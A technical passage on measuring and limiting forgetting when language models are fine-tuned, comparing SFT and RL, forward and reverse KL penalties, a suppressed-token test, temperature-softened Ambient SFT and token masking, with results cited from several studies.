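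The language-model experiments described at the start compared the best trade-offs that SFT and RL could reach across dozens of models trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs. DeepSeek R1 wrote the example answers in mathematics and GPT-4o those in chemistry. The same gap between SFT and RL appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and had to remember how to open and close drawers. Larger models started with better general abilities but still faced the trade-off, and SFT on chemistry reduced those abilities by a similar amount at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

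RL on language models took too much compute to run to convergence, so the researchers also built a toy version. A small network learned two tasks from 500 images each, naming items of clothing and telling whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so they could vary the SFT data, for example by labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Each method produced about 500 models, counting those saved partway through training.

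Forgetting in all these models followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL. The table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic function of each measure explained.

| Measure of change | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
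| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Forward KL was only slightly better than reverse KL, so the result gives little reason to prefer either direction as a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit in language models (71 per cent) to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

In a more direct test, they calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the base model for each digit image, and used it to label the SFT data. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with RL. The paper gives the objective as forward KL, but that would be infinite here, because the new distribution gives zero probability to wrong labels to which the base model gives some probability. The natural solution is to rescale the base model's probabilities over the correct labels, which minimises reverse KL. The paper's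 theorem about RL also uses reverse KL, showing that under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the base model by that measure.

This test is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't test a penalty. The special labels gave the network an easier target among many correct ones, whereas a penalty leaves the target unchanged and pulls the model back towards its old predictions.

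The correlation could also have a common cause. A higher learning rate or a longer run moves the weights further, which raises both the KL on the new task and the forgetting. A penalty on new-task text lowers that KL directly, but the weights may still change in ways that damage other behaviour. The toy experiments included GRPO with a KL weight of 0.1, but the language-model runs had no penalty. Scholz and colleagues added a penalty on translation text, citing *RL's Razor* as its source, and it prevented little of the general forgetting. KL on the new task takes little compute to measure and is best used as a warning that a run may have gone too far, which tests on old tasks can then confirm.

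### What an average hides

Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal at a few token positions and hardly at all elsewhere. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on mathematics. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and RL models' next-token probabilities at every position in the RL models' answers to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The divergence was close to zero at over 83 per cent of positions for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at over 98 per cent for SimpleRL, a more constrained method. An SFT version of the same model changed at many more positions.

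The few changed positions had a large effect. When the researchers let the base model write an answer but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL model's choices, accuracy rose towards that of the RL model. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The changes were largest on average near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach.

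These were mostly improvements on the task the models had trained for. Damage on other tasks could be just as concentrated, and an average KL would then hide it. Suppose token B falls from 0.30 to 0.01 at 10 positions out of 1,000, token A gains the difference, and nothing else changes. The average forward KL is 0.0078 nats. A fall from 0.30 to 0.246 at all 1,000 positions, which few users would notice, would give the same average.

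The developer should look at the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the per-token KL as well as its mean. It also helps to compute these figures separately for the first 20 tokens of each answer, since an early change can alter the rest of the answer.

### A direct test for suppression

The most direct way to check the penalty is to count the likely tokens that fine-tuning has suppressed. The base model writes answers to a varied set of prompts at temperature 1, and then both the base model and the fine-tuned model process this text. A token counts as suppressed if the base model gives it a probability above 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives it less than a tenth of that probability.

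```
with no_gradients():
    p0 = softmax(to_float32(base_model(text)))
    p  = softmax(to_float32(model(text)))

likely     = (p0 > 0.1) & mask
suppressed = likely & (p < p0 / 10)
rate       = sum(suppressed) / sum(likely)
```

The test covers every likely token at each position, including those the base model didn't sample. In the running example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, it checks A and B. Before training, the rate should be exactly zero.

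If a token's probability starts above 0.1 and falls tenfold, the forward KL at that position is at least 0.14 nats, whichever tokens gain the lost probability. An average KL of 0.01 nats can therefore occur with suppressed tokens at up to about 7 per cent of positions, or 35 positions in a 500-token answer. Counting the suppressed tokens shows whether the actual figure is near that limit or near zero.

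The test text must be separate from the penalty text, and some of it should come from other sources. Tokens in the same answer are not independent, so the number of answers is a better guide to precision than the number of tokens. If none of 300 answers contains a suppressed token, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar answers would.

Reading the flagged passages is also worthwhile, because some changes will be intended. For instance, a legal model may have stopped giving an outdated rule. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a second count that uses a threefold fall as its threshold would catch milder losses.

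Small decreases across many tokens can make a whole answer much less likely without any single token failing the test. To detect this, the developer can calculate log P0(x) − log P(x) for each sampled answer x. A value of 5 means the answer has become about 150 times less likely, which can happen if each of 500 tokens loses only 0.01 nats of log probability.

### Other measurements

The suppression test can't detect new behaviour, because it uses only text that the base model wrote. To detect new behaviour, the developer also needs samples from the fine-tuned model, generated with the same prompts, temperature and length limit. The developer can then consider forward KL on the base model's answers alongside reverse KL on the fine-tuned model's answers.

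| Forward KL on base model's answers | Reverse KL on fine-tuned model's answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Little has changed on these prompts |
| High | Low | The model has lost some of its old answers |
| Low | High | The model has added new behaviour |
| High | High | The model has replaced old behaviour with new |

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, made a similar comparison after training Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL to make fewer false claims. They computed forward KL on answers from both models, separating tokens in well-supported claims from those in unsupported ones. The KL was 10 to 20 per cent larger on unsupported claims, where they wanted the model to change, though it varied a lot between runs. They also checked for side effects they couldn't identify from KL. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training,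 so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time.

The fine-tuned model's entropy should be compared with the base model's on the same prompts. A fall suggests a loss of variety, and a rise can mean the text is becoming random. Forward KL tends to raise entropy, as Zucchet and Linderman showed for distillation, so high entropy alone doesn't prove the model has kept its good answers.

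Pass@k checks whether the variety is useful. With n samples for a question, c of them correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The value of k has to be large enough to show the loss. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with SFT, and on the AIME 2025 competition the base model overtook it only at about k = 140. At k = 32, their SFT model was still ahead, by 56.7 per cent to 53.3. That competition has only 30 questions, so this lead amounts to one question.

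Benchmarks for old skills should include some close to the new task, since the translation models lost control over tone and gender even when their general scores held up. They should also measure the quality of the answers. Elastic weight consolidation partly preserved the Spanish model's ability to write longer translations on request, but its COMET score fell from around 87 to 74.3 when it was given that instruction. A test that only measured length would have missed this drop in quality.

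### Common failures

| Failure | Signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't learn the new task | Task loss levels off early, and a run with λ = 0 does much better | Lower λ, or move the penalty off the task text |
| Unwanted base behaviour survives | Old errors keep appearing in a steady share of samples | Remove those contexts from the penalty text and add examples of the new behaviour |
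| The text becomes too random | Entropy rises above the base model's, and samples contain odd words | Lower λ, sample at a lower temperature, or add a small reverse KL penalty |
| Protection doesn't spread | KL is low on the penalty text but high elsewhere | Use more varied text, and fresh texts instead of repeats |

If the model fails to learn, the penalty may not be the cause, and the run with λ = 0 will show whether it is. The formula for the SFT optimum can also help. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on the task text, the loss on a previously very unlikely token can't go below about 0.1 nats. If the loss stalls at 2 nats, that limit is not the reason, and the run may be too short, as it may have been in the arithmetic test by Kaczér and colleagues.

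The penalty itself can add randomness. In the four-token example with D as the target and λ = 1, the blended target has an entropy of 1.13 nats, higher than the base model's 0.93, even though the training data had no randomness. The model divides its probability between two styles, and sampling can switch between them mid-answer.

One can check whether protection spreads by measuring forward KL on the penalty text, on unused text from the same source, and on text from a different source. A gap between the first two means the model has learned to match the particular penalty texts and needs more of them. A gap between the second and third means the source is too narrow. Even closely related skills may need separate coverage. When Scholz and colleagues mixed examples of grammatical gender control into the training data, accuracy on that skill was 77.9 per cent, against 17.8 with plain SFT,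 but accuracy on formality control was 53.7 per cent, slightly below the 56.1 with plain SFT.

### Softening the penalty with temperature

When no weight gives an acceptable balance, the developer can change what the penalty compares. Ambient SFT, the method that Daras and colleagues propose, applies a forward KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples but first flattens both models' probabilities. It divides all logits by a temperature T, usually 2.5, and computes

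KL(p0,T || p,T), where p0,T and p,T are the two softened distributions

Applying a temperature T to both distributions in the penalty is meant to use the base model's rough ranking of tokens without relying on its exact probabilities. At T = 1, this is the ordinary forward KL penalty. As T grows, both distributions approach uniform and the penalty approaches zero.

The gradient on token j's logit becomes (p,T(j) − p0,T(j)) / T. In the four-token example, softening with T = 2.5 changes the base probabilities to about 0.41, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.08. The greatest possible pull falls from 0.30 to 0.125 on B and rises from 0.01 to 0.03 on D. Temperature matching therefore protects likely tokens less, and rare tokens more, than ordinary forward KL does. The next table shows the optimum when the example answer contains D.

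| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, λ = 1/3 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.753 |
| T = 2.5, λ = 1/3 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.931 |
| T = 1, λ = 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.931 |

Softening here has much the same effect as a weaker ordinary penalty, so a fair test also has to tune the penalty's weight at T = 1. Daras and colleagues report each rival method at its best setting. The table below shows their results from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 21,000 instruction examples. The weight penalty pulls the model's weights towards their original values, and the last column averages the relative change from SFT over eight benchmarks.

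| Training | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Trivia | Instruction following | Average change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 37.9 | +9.0% |
| SFT | 24.3 | 61.0 | 36.3 | 58.8 | |
| Weight penalty | 35.0 | 72.3 | 45.6 | 41.8 | +15.3% |
| Forward KL, T = 1 | 35.1 | 71.5 | 43.8 | 49.2 | +17.0% |
| Ambient SFT, T = 2.5 | 40.4 | 72.3 | 43.8 | 52.3 | +20.3% |

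Ambient SFT was better than ordinary forward KL at both mathematics and instruction following. However, the average score across the eight benchmarks overstates the benefit of all the penalties, because most of the benchmarks test skills the base model already had. Even the base model without fine-tuning has a higher average than SFT. On instruction following, the main new skill, plain SFT scored highest for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tied with Ambient SFT at 14 billion. Setting a separate temperature for each of the 21 sources in the training data closed most or all of this gap. At 8 billion parameters, it raised the instruction-following score from 71.7 to 78.6, compared with 77.1 for SFT.

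The ordinary penalty did far better here than in the translation study, although it used only the fine-tuning text in both cases. It prevented 7.5 of the 9.3 points of loss that SFT caused on trivia. One reason may be its weight, which was equivalent to λ = 1 instead of 0.05. The fine-tuning text was also much broader, so it probably included contexts close to those in the benchmarks.

Softening mattered more when the model had to learn a very different way of answering. Daras and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on about 22,000 examples of long reasoning. SFT raised its AIME 2024 score from 10.6 to 39.8. The score was 36.2 with the ordinary forward KL penalty and 44.5 with Ambient SFT. Across six benchmarks, the ordinary penalty was on average 7.3 per cent worse than SFT, and Ambient SFT was 3.5 per cent better.

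A third set of experiments adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to five kinds of text. Ambient SFT lowered the loss on news from 2.01 to 1.68 and on Python code from 0.80 to 0.70, but made almost no difference on scientific abstracts and product reviews. These figures measure learning on the new text, not retention. The gains were largest where the base model already predicted the text well, so it may be worth measuring the base model's loss on the new data before choosing this method.

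### Leaving some tokens out

Another way to limit damage is to stop training on the tokens that cause it. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens in the training answers to which the model gives low probability while being nearly certain of something else. They are often specific names or errors in the data. One remedy is to mask these tokens, or drop them from the SFT loss. The paper tests this by masking tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy. Its preferred method instead multiplies each token's loss by a measure of the model's entropy at that position, so the model learns less from tokens that contradict a confident prediction.

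Masking and entropy weighting don't need a frozen copy of the base model, but Scholz and colleagues found little benefit from them in translation. On the larger Spanish model, the general average was 55.8 after SFT, 55.0 with masking and 57.8 with entropy weighting, and neither method preserved the translation controls. There was almost nothing to mask. About 2,600 tokens in each batch had low probability and about 2,800 had low entropy, but on average fewer than one had both, because the model's predictions were uncertain where it gave the translation low probability.

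They also tried masking the tokens to which the base model gave the lowest probability, regardless of its confidence. In the small Arabic model, this preserved more general ability than SFT (41.3 against 36.8) but lowered COMET from 84.3 to 81.9. In the larger Spanish model, both scores were worse than with SFT.

Selective projection decay worked better. This method pulls a group of weights back towards the base model only when the latest update seems likely to raise the loss, and leaves the other weights free. On the larger Spanish model, it kept a general average of 60.2 and a control average of 53.3, while SFT's control average was 32.3. No other method without extra examples of those controls came close, but selective projection decay still scored 18 points below the base model.

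Liu and colleagues mask tokens for nearly the opposite reason. Imitating one answer at an uncertain position removes the alternatives, so they mask tokens where the model's entropy is high or its reverse KL from the base model is large. On those tokens they add a reverse KL penalty and an entropy bonus. After training on 3,000 mathematics examples with this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.7 per cent at pass@1 and 68.4 per cent at pass@32 on four competitions, compared with 41.0 and 63.3 per cent for SFT. The method therefore added variety without losing accuracy, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of masking from the effects of the penalty and bonus.

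Reducing the loss at confident positions protects the model's confident predictions. Masking uncertain positions is closer to the purpose of a forward KL penalty because it protects the model's range of alternatives. Before trying either, a developer should count how many tokens the rule would affect in a typical batch.
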